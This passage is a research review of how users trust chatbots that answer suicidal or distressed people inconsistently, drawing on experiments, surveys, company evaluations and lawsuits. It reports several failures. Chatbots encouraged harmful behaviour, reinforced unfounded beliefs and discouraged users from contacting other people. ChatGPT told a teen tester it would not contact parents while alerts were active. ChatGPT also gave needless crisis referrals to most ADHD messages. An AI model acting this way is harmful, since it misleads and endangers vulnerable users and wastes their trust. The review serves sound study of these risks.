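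Sources alone work best when the chatbot is right half the time, but when it is right 90% of the time, people do better if they also get an explanation. That calculation treats every mistake as equally bad. If following a wrong answer does more than about seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one, sources alone are better even at 90%. Both calculations assume that people would behave the same way with a more reliable chatbot.

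Sources can help only if they are good and people read them. The links in the experiment were real and mostly accurate, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When the chatbot's answer was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who were offered sources but didn't open any. Some of this difference may be because more careful people chose to click. People can use a link to check a fact such as a maximum dose, but not to find out whether a chatbot will respond well to someone who says she wants to die.

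Stated uncertainty can also reduce reliance. Nahar and colleagues cite an experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less confident in a language model and less likely to rely on it. Whether this improves calibration depends on which answers include the phrases. Suppose a chatbot gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. If it expresses doubt about 10 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones, a user who ignores the doubtful answers avoids 10 errors and loses 8 good answers. If it expresses doubt about a random fifth of its answers, she avoids 4 errors and loses 16 good answers on average.

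Steyvers and colleagues found a related benefit in the experiment described earlier, where people's estimates improved when the wording of explanations matched the model's internal confidence. A chatbot that added a standard warning to every health answer would give people no information about its confidence in each one.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, tested two other brief notices with students, one giving assurances about privacy and the other warning about the limits of the chatbot's professional role. Both notices are general, so neither helps a user identify which reply to doubt. The study also measured intentions to seek professional help, which matter more in a crisis than trust ratings, but people who say they would call a counsellor may not do so.

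### Repairing trust after an error

After a user notices a chatbot's error, a company can try to win back their trust by handing them over to a human agent. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The impact of AI hallucination on the chatbot service quality in e-commerce*, which reports two experiments with 236 and 364 people. Participants used a scripted shopping chatbot that gave varying amounts of false product information, and some also got help from a human agent.

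The human agent softened the effect of the chatbot's errors on ratings of its service and reduced people's frustration, but did not significantly reduce their *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding two conflicting beliefs. Customers had believed that the chatbot was reliable and then saw that it was not, and a human can solve their problem without changing what they learned about the chatbot.

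That may be good for calibration. If the chatbot has not improved, a user who trusts it less after an error usually judges it more accurately, and restoring her earlier trust would make her more likely to be misled again. The experiments measured opinions of the service, so they do not show whether people would rely on the chatbot's next answer. Research cited in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* suggests that apologizing and accepting responsibility can also affect trust, which raises the same concern if nothing else changes.

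A shopper who got the wrong screen size from a chatbot probably welcomes a handover to a human who can correct it. But someone in a crisis who chose a chatbot because she did not want to talk to a person may see the handover itself as the failure, especially if it comes without warning.

### No experiment on unpredictable crisis support

No published experiment, including those from 2026, appears to have randomly assigned people to different chatbot responses to suicidal thoughts and measured their trust or reliance. The experiments on contradictions used trivia and trolley problems, and the experiments on refusals used general questions or imagined motives. Their results suggest how users might react to inconsistent crisis support, but the experiments did not measure those reactions directly.

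The closest work is a survey, *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026). Participants ranked six possible AI responses to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves and that part of them wants to do it. The top choice was to acknowledge the person before showing crisis resources. Participants were split on connecting the person to a human immediately, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

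The researchers also scored each person's preference on a scale from −3 (continued conversation) to +3 (crisis resources or a handover). The score averaged +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those who had had such thoughts and +0.07 among those with at least two signs of risk. If companies designed crisis responses around the average user's preference, they would favour resources or a handover more than the people most at risk do.

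Participants saw all six options together and ranked them by what they thought they would want. The ranking cannot show how someone would feel after getting sympathy on Monday and only a hotline number on Tuesday, or whether they would call the number or tell the chatbot less next time.

Researchers could test how people react to inconsistent replies without giving anyone a dangerous one by using two responses that clinicians consider acceptable, such as a supportive message that ends with a helpline and one that first asks what keeps the person from seeking help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* provides a list of good practices, based on clinical guidelines and expert consensus, that could guide the choice. The list includes naming specific sources of help, admitting the chatbot's limits, asking about barriers to getting help and persisting more when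 the risk is more severe.

Participants would imagine being the user in a series of conversations over several days. As in the tests suggested earlier, all groups would see the two types of response equally often. The groups would differ in how predictable the responses were and in whether anyone explained the variation.

The researchers could offer participants a real link to support and record who opened it, as well as asking them to predict the chatbot's next response and say what they would disclose. This design would still leave out people in an acute crisis, because it would be unethical to expose them to deliberately unpredictable support.

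## Surveys and interviews with people who sought support from chatbots

Unlike the experiments, surveys and interviews can reach people who have already turned to a chatbot when they were in distress. These studies provide evidence about trust and what users remember doing after a conversation, but hardly any of them measure inconsistency.

### Trust among users and non-users

KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, polled 1,343 American adults in February and March and found that 16% had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year. The share was 28% among adults under 30 and 30% among people without health insurance. Among those who had used AI this way, 62% trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to give reliable mental health information, compared with 16% of other adults.

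The cause of this gap is unclear from the poll. Good experiences may have raised users' trust, or people who already trusted AI may have been more likely to try it. Both are consistent with Lee and See's account of trust and use. The 62% does at least include people who tried a chatbot once in the past year, got only a hotline number and gave up. But only 234 respondents had used AI for mental health, so the margin of error for them is 8 percentage points.

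Even among adults who had entered personal medical information into an AI tool, 65% were concerned about its privacy. Of adults who used AI for mental health, 42% followed up with a mental health professional, so about 9% of all adults used AI in this way and did not follow up. Some of them may have relied on it too much, but many probably looked up a symptom or a coping technique and did not need a professional.

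*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, describes a June survey of 3,488 adults. About a third used chatbots for health, and only 5% of these users found the information unhelpful. Fifteen percent of all adults used chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor, the kind of judgement that ChatGPT Health often got wrong in January.

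The public was much less positive about emotional support. When asked about people who use chatbots for depression, 36% thought chatbots hurt them more than they help, and 17% thought the opposite. Adults under 30 were also pessimistic (41% thought chatbots do more to hurt and 23% more to help), although they are more likely than older adults to use chatbots for emotional support. Some young people may use a chatbot despite a low opinion of it, or may think it harms others but not themselves. The users and the pessimists may also be largely different people.

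Neither organisation asked whether people had received conflicting answers.

### How users remember reacting to errors

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, used an online survey to ask people how false but plausible answers had affected their trust. The survey ran in December 2024 and January 2025 and had mostly open questions. Of the 192 participants, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland or Austria, 187 had used a language model. Their trust was unchanged in 49% of cases, fell slightly in 20% and fell a great deal in 31%.

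The 49% figure probably overstates how resilient trust was. About a third of participants had never knowingly come across such an error or were unsure whether they had, so many of them had nothing to react to. Others had little trust to lose because they had been sceptical from the start.

Some of the large losses of trust seem to have come from the survey itself, which included an example of a false answer. After seeing it, one participant wrote that "every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". The participant had learned only that a convincing answer could be false, and nothing new about the answers they had received before. Someone who learns that a friend got the opposite medical advice from the same chatbot might similarly doubt its past answers.

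About one participant in nine adjusted their trust to the situation. One trusted ChatGPT's information 100% when a mistake would not matter, but 70–80% when the answer had to be right. Higher stakes do not make ChatGPT less accurate, so this person was probably describing how readily they would act on an answer rather than how accurate they thought it was. Such caution is sensible under the earlier rule for deciding when to rely on a chatbot. The answer also shows that a survey question about "trust" can measure reliance instead.

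Ryser and colleagues asked about everyday chatbot use, mostly for tasks such as brainstorming and improving texts. Their participants could often recognise a poor answer and discard it, which is harder for someone deciding whether to tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts.

### Why people in distress choose a chatbot

The ranking of crisis responses in the previous section comes from a larger study, *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, which began with 3.3 million posts from Reddit communities about mental health and AI. Software picked out 2,008 posts that seemed to mention both AI use and severe distress, and the researchers read 230 posts closely for common themes. In one post, which the researchers reworded to protect the user's privacy, the user complained that chatbots "often give contradictory responses" to descriptions of the same situation.

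The researchers then surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Just over half reported having suicidal thoughts in the past year. Most (71.3%) were already in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. The table shows the most relevant reasons they gave for turning to AI. Each person could choose several.

| Reason for using AI for emotional support | Participants |
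|---|---|
| Did not want to burden or worry another person | 62.4% |
| Worried about judgement or misunderstanding | 53.0% |
| Could not afford professional support | 30.7% |
| Could not get professional support soon enough | 29.2% |
| Did not think the concern was serious enough for professional help | 27.7% |
| Feared what might happen after telling a professional | 21.3% |

The list included more reasons involving other people than reasons involving access to care, which may have affected the totals. Still, 49.0% chose a reason involving other people as their most important one, and many of those who did had someone they could have talked to.

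Three quarters of participants found their conversations with AI helpful or relieving often or very often, and 3.0% found them harmful often or very often. Yet 54.0% reported that a chatbot had at some point encouraged a harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to other people or reinforced an unfounded belief. The share was 44.1% among people without active suicidal thoughts, 66.7% among people with such thoughts and 90.5% among the 21 people who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital in the past year.

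A chatbot can therefore seem helpful overall to someone who has also seen it respond badly. People at higher risk reported more harm but no less benefit. Heavier use does not explain the difference, because people who used AI more often were no more likely to report these harmful behaviours. Chatbots may respond worse to more severe distress, or people in severe distress may remember and interpret responses differently. The true rates could also be higher, since a user who still holds an unfounded belief is unlikely to report that a chatbot reinforced it.

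The researchers asked about 15 chatbot behaviours, but not about the contradictory answers described in the Reddit complaint. The closest behaviour was giving generic or repetitive responses, which is nearly the opposite problem. Four in five participants had experienced this, and those who experienced it more often also reported worse outcomes. One participant complained that the chatbot did not pick up where the last conversation had ended and "gives the same answers as previous". Users may therefore dislike repeated answers after their situation has changed, as well as contradictory advice about the same situation.

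### What people did after a referral

Chatbots had suggested professional or crisis support to 89.1% of the participants in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*. Of these participants, 97.9% approved of chatbots making this suggestion, although that figure probably includes people who answered that it depends on the situation. The paper reports outright approval of 72% to 87% for helpful behaviours in general.

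A chatbot's suggestion to seek professional help had no detectable link to contacting a professional. The odds ratio was 1.09 (1 means no association), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 1.86, so the data are compatible with a moderate benefit or a moderate harm. Most participants were already in care, and those in therapy had 2.33 times the odds of contacting a professional. Chatbots may also have suggested professional help most often to people who were reluctant to seek it, which would hide any benefit.

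The association was clearer for suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer. People who received one had about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. The suggestion may have worked because it was easier to follow than a referral to a professional. But a chatbot is more likely to suggest calling a sister if the user has mentioned one, so the survey cannot show that the suggestion caused the call.

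For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, researchers recruited 53 American adults through Mental Health America, a non-profit, in May and June 2025 and asked each to describe their most memorable experience of turning to AI in a mental health crisis. Most had used ChatGPT, and 79.2% were satisfied with the conversation. Afterwards, 22% used a coping technique that the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care, 18% talked to a friend or relative and 16% went to sleep. One person described the chatbot as a bridge that got them through to the morning, when they could call their therapist.

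None of the 53 participants reported contacting a helpline, even those the chatbot had repeatedly told to do so. The researchers conclude that referrals did not lead these users to helplines and could add to their distress. The first conclusion is plausible, but the study is weak evidence about how often referrals work. Only four people described active suicidal thoughts, and the paper does not report how many participants received a referral. Over half had never tried a helpline and only three were often or always likely to use one, so most were probably reluctant before the chatbot suggested it. Even if all 53 had received a referral, zero calls would be statistically compatible with a true call rate of up to about 7%.

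The high satisfaction could partly reflect who chose to take part. People who were badly let down may have stopped following the subject, and anyone who died could not answer. Suppose 100 people turn to a chatbot in a crisis and 60 are satisfied. If half of the satisfied people answer a survey about it but only a fifth of the others do, the researchers will hear from 30 satisfied people and 8 dissatisfied ones. They will report 79% satisfaction, almost exactly the study's figure, although the true rate is 60%.

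Asking for the most memorable experience also favours dramatic conversations over typical ones, and participants relied on memory alone to describe them. The researchers did not ask for transcripts, to protect participants' privacy. If someone remembers that a chatbot "mostly" told them to call a helpline, nobody can check how many of its replies did so or what the person had written before each one. The person may also have forgotten contradictions between replies, or never noticed them. Surveys can therefore miss much of the inconsistency found in repeated tests, even when participants answer as accurately as they can.

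### How the preference for escalation was scored

In the ranking task from *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, the average preference for crisis resources or a handover fell from +1.30 among people without recent suicidal thoughts to +0.07 among people with at least two signs of risk. The researchers calculated each person's score from the ranks they gave to six responses, where 1 is the most appropriate and 6 the least:

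score = mean rank of the three engagement responses − mean rank of the three resource or handover responses

They contrast resources and handover with "engagement and tailoring", which implies the grouping in the table. The ranks are an invented example.

| Response to someone who mentions suicidal thoughts | Group | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a few safety questions, then give tailored resources | Engagement | 1 |
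| Acknowledge the person, then show crisis resources | Resources or handover | 2 |
| Ask what help the person wants and offer options | Engagement | 3 |
| Show crisis resources immediately | Resources or handover | 4 |
| Connect the person to a human immediately | Resources or handover | 5 |
| Keep talking, and give resources only on request or in clear danger | Engagement | 6 |

This person gave the engagement responses a mean rank of 3.33 and the others 3.67, so her score is −0.33. Her first choice ends with a referral, and her last choice is the only one that withholds resources, yet by her score she leans against resources and handover. A low score can therefore mean that someone wants a better referral rather than no referral.

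The score also combines two very different kinds of escalation. Showing a hotline number leaves the user in control, while immediately connecting them to a human may not. Opinion on immediate connection was sharply divided, so it could account for much of the difference between the groups. Separate averages for each of the six responses would show whether people at higher risk object to hotline numbers, to immediate connection or to both.

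The average of +0.07 among people at higher risk means that opposing preferences roughly cancelled each other out. Everyone leans at least slightly one way, because the six ranks add up to 21, an odd number, and can't divide equally between the two groups of responses. Any fixed response that a company chose for all high-risk users would go against the preferences of many of them.

The participants were calm enough to complete a half-hour questionnaire. Their answers may differ from what they would want during a crisis or what would keep them safe.

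### Refusals that felt like a loss of support

*Beyond the Single Turn* examined how people who have come to depend on a chatbot experience its refusals and referrals. In August 2025, the researchers surveyed 32 people who used language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. The study counted polite changes of subject as refusals, along with plain statements that the chatbot cannot help.

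Users came to the chatbot with expectations from news stories, friends and their own good conversations, and several described a refusal as a breach of the relationship. One felt "kind of betrayed" when ChatGPT would not take his side in an online argument, although he knew it was a machine with safety rules. Another felt angry and sad, as if he were losing a friend. Rempel's high-trust couples stayed calm about disappointments, but attachment seems to have made refusals more painful for these users. The interviews had no comparison group of less attached users, so it is unclear which pattern is more common.

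The man who felt he was losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help, and wished he had listened sooner. He also lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, so he could act on the advice. Survey participants likewise rated the short-term effects of refusals as slightly harmful (3.49 on a seven-point scale) and the long-term effects as about neutral (4.07). Users might therefore judge a refusal differently if researchers ask them about it a month later rather than the same evening.

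Those ratings were for scenarios based on Reddit posts and news reports, which mostly described bad experiences. Only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal while seeking support. The professionals rated refusals as somewhat more helpful than the users did, but the samples were small and the difference could be due to chance.

One user had come to prefer flat refusals to gentle redirections, although people in the controlled experiments disliked flat refusals most. A flat refusal had made her feel ashamed, but she could at least tell that something she had written had triggered it. She called gentle redirections "camouflage" because stock phrases appeared in the middle of a seemingly normal reply, and she could no longer tell when she was hearing the voice she was used to. She thought newer users might find redirections kinder because they have not yet learned to recognise them.

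Referrals hurt some people in a different way. A man whose chatbot told him to see a doctor felt "infantilized" because he already knew he could. A disabled woman found suggestions such as taking a walk outside distressing because they ignored her circumstances. The professionals generally supported referrals anyway, because they considered a language model's output too unpredictable to rely on in a crisis.

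### Fear of what happens after a disclosure

About one in five participants in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant, who cares for her husband with Alzheimer's disease, worried that nobody would look after him if she were hospitalised. The paper connects such fears with earlier research in which people avoided professional care because they feared involuntary hospitalisation or encounters with the police. That research includes Blanchard and Farber's 2020 study of patients who hid suicidal thoughts from their therapists.

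If patients hide suicidal thoughts from a therapist to avoid these consequences, users might hide them from a chatbot that can alert someone. The comparison is strongest for alerts and handovers. A crisis banner has no effect outside the chat unless the user acts on it, though calling the number can have consequences. One woman interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* avoided 988 because it had once checked her location and she feared the police might visit. The researchers note that American crisis lines can trace a caller or send the police if they believe the danger is immediate.

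Patients hide things from human clinicians, but this does not show that unpredictable responses are the cause. Therapists usually have rules about when they must act, and some explain them at the start. One therapist in the interviews tells every patient that she has to take steps if she becomes very concerned that they will kill themselves. A patient who hears this and stays silent is avoiding a consequence they can foresee. The survey item about fearing "what might happen" could equally describe someone who is sure they would be hospitalised and someone who has no idea what would happen.

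The difference between the two fears can be seen in a hypothetical example in which 1,000 users have suicidal thoughts, and 200 of them have a plan. Chatbot A alerts a relative whenever a user mentions a plan and never otherwise. Chatbot B alerts a relative after 20% of all disclosures, chosen at random. If all 1,000 users disclosed, each chatbot would send 200 alerts.

| Largest risk of an alert the user will accept | With chatbot A | With chatbot B |
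|---|---|---|
| 10% | Tells it about suicidal thoughts, hides a plan | Hides everything |
| 30% | Tells it about suicidal thoughts, hides a plan | Tells it everything |

The unpredictable chatbot is worse for cautious users, because 800 people without a plan lose a place to talk about their thoughts. But everyone in the example learns from the predictable one to leave out any plan, which is the most dangerous information. Explaining the rules could therefore increase disclosure overall but reduce disclosure of plans. The example assumes that users know both rules and want to avoid an alert, but many people would want one.

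Some users want human help but do not know how to get it. In another paraphrased Reddit post, someone asked whether triggering all of a chatbot's safety protocols would bring human intervention, and whether they could reach a person by phone without doing that. A user like this might exaggerate the danger to get a response, while a frightened user of the same chatbot plays it down.

The stakes are highest for people who have no other support, because if they stopped confiding in the chatbot, they might confide in nobody. AI was the only mental health support for 16.3% of the survey's participants (about 33 people), and 70% of this group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year.

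### Dislike of escalation or of its unpredictability

Most of the complaints in these studies would remain if chatbots were perfectly predictable. The person whose chatbot kept repeating the helpline advice and the man who felt infantilised both objected to the response itself. The first knew very well what the chatbot would recommend next, and the second would probably have felt the same if every chatbot had sent him to a doctor every time.

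A few complaints concern unpredictability. The woman who preferred flat refusals wanted to know when a safeguard had taken over. The Reddit user who got contradictory answers could not tell which to believe. The man who felt betrayed is harder to classify, because if he had expected a refusal, he might have been just as annoyed or might never have asked.

Researchers could separate objections to a response from objections to its unpredictability by asking people how much they want the response and how sure they are about when they will get it. Someone who dislikes hotline numbers but can predict when a chatbot will give them may learn to word her messages to avoid them, and she needs a better response. If she instead welcomes the numbers but can't predict when they will appear, she may not get one when she needs it, so she needs the chatbot to respond more reliably.

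Of these surveys, *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* comes closest to measuring a wish for predictability. Its participants rated the importance of seven qualities in an AI's responses from 1 to 5. Honesty about uncertainty and limitations rated highest, at 4.46, followed by openness about the limits of privacy, at 4.34. Emotional warmth rated lowest, but at 3.99 it still mattered to participants. In the interviews for *Beyond the Single Turn*, users and professionals also wanted chatbots to explain their limits before a conversation becomes personal. One user wanted something close to informed consent, even if people had to sit through a short explanation first.

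## Records from deployed chatbots: conversations, product changes and lawsuits

Survey participants may forget what a chatbot told them, but the companies that run chatbots can examine the actual conversations. These companies mostly publish totals and test scores. Lawsuits add extracts from a small number of conversations, nearly all of which ended badly. These records don't measure trust directly, but they help to show whether users' trust is justified.

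### How many users are at risk

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the share had not changed, that would be about 1.35 million people a week.

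OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change this estimate a great deal, because such conversations are so rare. Suppose 1,500 of 1 million users show these signs, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 0.2% of everyone else. It will flag 1,350 people correctly and about 2,000 by mistake, so counting the flags would put the share at 0.33%, more than double the true 0.15%. If the same detector also triggered a banner, most people who saw it would not be at risk.

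### What the companies' scores measure

For its October 2025 update, OpenAI wrote guides to good and bad responses in three areas. It then ran automated tests on more than 1,000 conversations in each area, chosen because they were likely to draw a poor response. Separately, clinicians compared the new model's responses with those of GPT-4o.

| Area | Desired responses, earlier GPT-5 | Desired responses, October GPT-5 | Clinicians' finding: fewer poor responses than GPT-4o |
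|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Psychosis and mania | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% | 42% |

OpenAI chose hard cases, so the 91% is not the rate in everyday use. The company estimates that poor responses about suicide and self-harm fell by 65% in real conversations, but it gives no starting rate.

The automated scores imply that poor responses fell by 61% for suicide and self-harm, 89% for psychosis and mania, and 94% for emotional reliance, but the clinicians found reductions of only 39% to 52%. The clinicians' comparison should have produced larger reductions than the automated one, because OpenAI had already described GPT-4o as worse than the first GPT-5 in mental health emergencies. The two methods may have used different conversations, so the results do not contradict each other, but the automated scores alone would overstate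 the improvement.

Clinicians also agreed with one another on only 71–77% of responses. The automated score therefore measures how often the model meets OpenAI's standard, a standard that some clinicians would dispute in individual cases.

Like the pooled rates in the RAND tests, a score of 91% doesn't measure inconsistency, because the model might fail the same 9% of conversations every time or fail each conversation in 9% of attempts.

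### Why long conversations are harder

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that long conversations can weaken its safeguards. It said ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages might give an answer that its safety training should have prevented. Harrison Dupré, in *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens*, describes a similar problem in tests by Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab and Common Sense Media, where chatbots performed much worse in longer conversations modelled on how teenagers use them.

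This pattern is bad for trust calibration because a user who has had many good replies may trust the chatbot most when its safeguards have weakened.

In December 2025, Anthropic published test results for several versions of Claude. The first test used single messages with clear risk, and the second used longer conversations. In the third, Claude continued real conversations about mental health struggles, which users had shared through a feedback button. Older versions of Claude had handled the earlier part of these conversations, sometimes badly.

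| Model | Single messages | Longer conversations | Continuing real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The percentages show how often each model responded appropriately. The tests used different scenarios, so the useful comparison is between models on the same test. From Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, the score rose by 1.4 percentage points on single messages, 30 on longer conversations and 55 on real conversations. Testing only single messages, as most of the studies described earlier did, would have missed nearly all of this improvement.

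The third test also shows that consistency within a conversation can be harmful. Anthropic explains that Claude reads the earlier replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them, which makes changing course harder. A newer model that changes course is safer, but the user may feel the chatbot has suddenly turned against her. Anthropic ran these tests without the instructions Claude receives in the consumer app, so the app's rates may differ.

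OpenAI has since reported progress too. In October 2025, it estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on a new set of long, difficult conversations. In May 2026, it reported that safe responses had improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the warning signs were spread over several chats. It did not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

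The results across several chats depend partly on the safety summaries described in the first section. In OpenAI's own evaluations, these summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a summary could make ChatGPT unusually cautious in a later chat, and the user might not know why.

Google's April 2026 update, by Jones Bell and Richardson, describes Gemini's new crisis notices but gives no response rates. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* reports that the change came amid a growing number of lawsuits over users' emotional dependence on chatbots.

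### Changes that existing users noticed

The withdrawal of GPT-4o drew the strongest public reaction of any change to ChatGPT. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT's menu without notice when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. After users complained, it restored the model within days for those who paid. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. Users protested both times, so the lack of warning cannot have been their only objection.

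OpenAI had a safety reason to change how the chatbot responded. It had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It trained the October version of GPT-5 to encourage users to connect with other people. In one published example, a user prefers talking to AI, and ChatGPT replies that it is there to add to what people give, not to replace them. A safer reply like this might feel like a rejection to someone who relied on GPT-4o for companionship.

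OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, and that the same share show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The protesters probably came disproportionately from the attached users, so their reaction doesn't show how the average user felt.

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, faced the same problem earlier. After Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023, some users described grief and said their companion had become cold or turned into someone else. Many of them had valued the companion's familiar personality as well as the feature. Trust in a companion may therefore depend on whether it stays recognisably the same, which matters less to someone who uses a chatbot to look up symptoms.

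OpenAI announced on 2 September 2025 that it would switch some sensitive chats to reasoning models. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) gives the company's reason, which is that these models apply its safety guidelines more consistently. Switching could therefore make responses to distressed users more alike, while suddenly changing the chatbot's voice in the middle of each user's conversation. The interviewee who described gentle redirections as "camouflage" disliked a similar change of voice, although her interview took place before the switching began.

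### The same messages before and after a new teen mode

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and study features for users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports the fullest outside comparison of a chatbot's responses before and after a product change. Its testers sent ChatGPT a large set of messages in July and early August, then repeated them after the launch on the same kinds of accounts.

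Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health messages warranted a crisis resource. The table shows how often ChatGPT named a hotline when answering these 201 messages on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| Subject | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
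| Mood | 44% | 0% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |
| All subjects | 33% | 23% |

The overall change is the net result of large changes in opposite directions. Replies to messages about depression usually included a hotline number in July but did so much less often in September, while replies to messages about drugs included one much more often. A teenager who had learned in July what to expect on either topic would have been wrong in September.

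ChatGPT kept referring teenagers to other people. The share of responses that offered a hotline, a specific type of professional or a general medical resource fell slightly, from 77% to 74%, while the share that encouraged them to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. Advice to tell an adult may suit a 13-year-old better than a hotline number, unless the problem is an adult at home.

ChatGPT also asked far fewer questions after the launch. Only 13% of its responses to the 201 messages contained one, whereas almost all did before, often to check for immediate danger. A chatbot that doesn't ask has to guess how serious the situation is from the user's wording, so small differences in wording could matter more.

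ChatGPT also made unnecessary referrals. It gave a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 messages about ADHD, although the clinical experts judged that none of the 30 needed one. Common Sense Media suggests that teenagers who see many unnecessary referrals may stop reading them before they need one. This is a prediction, because its tests did not include real teenagers.

The comparison cannot show that the teen mode caused these changes, because OpenAI may have updated the underlying model in the same weeks. But a user would have experienced the same changes whatever the cause. The testers also did not measure how closely their scorers agreed.

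### Alerts and age settings that are hard to predict

OpenAI began alerting parents to what it calls "limited high-risk situations" in September 2025, and added alerts about eating disorders in August 2026. As the first section described, testers received no alerts from more than a dozen new accounts, but received a few from accounts they had used for weeks.

| Account registered to a 13-year-old | Messages that called for a crisis resource | Alerts to the parent | Delay |
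|---|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | 541 | 2 | 3 hours and 3 days |
| After the launch | 251 | 2 | Less than an hour each |

Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. OpenAI offered another explanation for the lack of alerts on the new accounts, saying that alerts work only after a parent's and a teenager's accounts have been linked for about three hours. This could explain some of the missing alerts but not all of them, since some of the accounts had been linked for longer. The tests were not designed to separate the effects of account history, time since linking and message content.

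The alerts that did arrive omitted the time of the conversation that triggered them, and no more came when the testers kept discussing the same subjects. A parent could easily take the silence after a first alert as a sign that the danger had passed.

Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media says in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) that parents who take OpenAI's announcements at face value will believe that the chatbot will tell them if their child is in trouble. Overreliance can therefore affect people who never use the chatbot. For example, a parent who counts on an alert might ask their child fewer questions.

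The teenager may have the opposite false belief. In one test on an account linked to a parent, with alerts turned on, ChatGPT told the tester it would not contact parents. That may have been literally true, since a separate system sends the alerts, but a teenager would probably take it as a promise of secrecy. If an alert reached her parents, she would have good reason to stop confiding in the chatbot.

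Trusted Contact, the version for adults, began to roll out on 7 May 2026. Users choose the contact, and ChatGPT tells them when an alert may follow. OpenAI also says that users can remove the contact at any time. An alert should therefore surprise them less, though they still cannot know what the reviewers will decide.

Human review could also add delay. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a very small team that could not keep up with disturbing messages. If the staff who review alerts had a similar backlog, OpenAI would struggle to meet its one-hour target.

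In August 2025, OpenAI said that it might report imminent threats to other people to law enforcement, but that it was not reporting self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that the company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no breakdown. A user who is afraid to mention suicide in case the police are told therefore cannot tell from the total whether OpenAI still does not report self-harm.

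Age settings can be just as unclear. OpenAI said in January 2026 that it would estimate users' ages and automatically give those it judged to be under 18 a more protected version. Adults misjudged as minors can verify their age to leave this version. Common Sense Media's testers wrote as young adolescents from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, sending about 1,000 messages over seven days. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged that the user was 13 but never switched an account to the teen mode. A parent who saw such a reply might reasonably assume that the teen protections were on.

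### Following one person over time

Researchers need to follow the same users for weeks or months to find out whether people ask repeatedly, grow attached or withdraw. Samples of separate conversations, such as the 20,000 from the mental health app Ash, are better for measuring how often a product misses a risk.

Even a complete chat history can be hard to interpret. Someone who stops writing about suicide may have recovered, found a therapist, moved to another chatbot or decided that this one was unsafe to confide in.

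A chatbot may also be the only one a person tells. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Her family knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, and saw her mental health get worse, but learned of the conversations only after her death. One case cannot show how common this is, but it does show why a fall in disclosures to a chatbot would not necessarily mean that people were telling someone else instead.

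### What the lawsuits allege

The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege in *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. According to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, they also allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with him, six times as often as he did.

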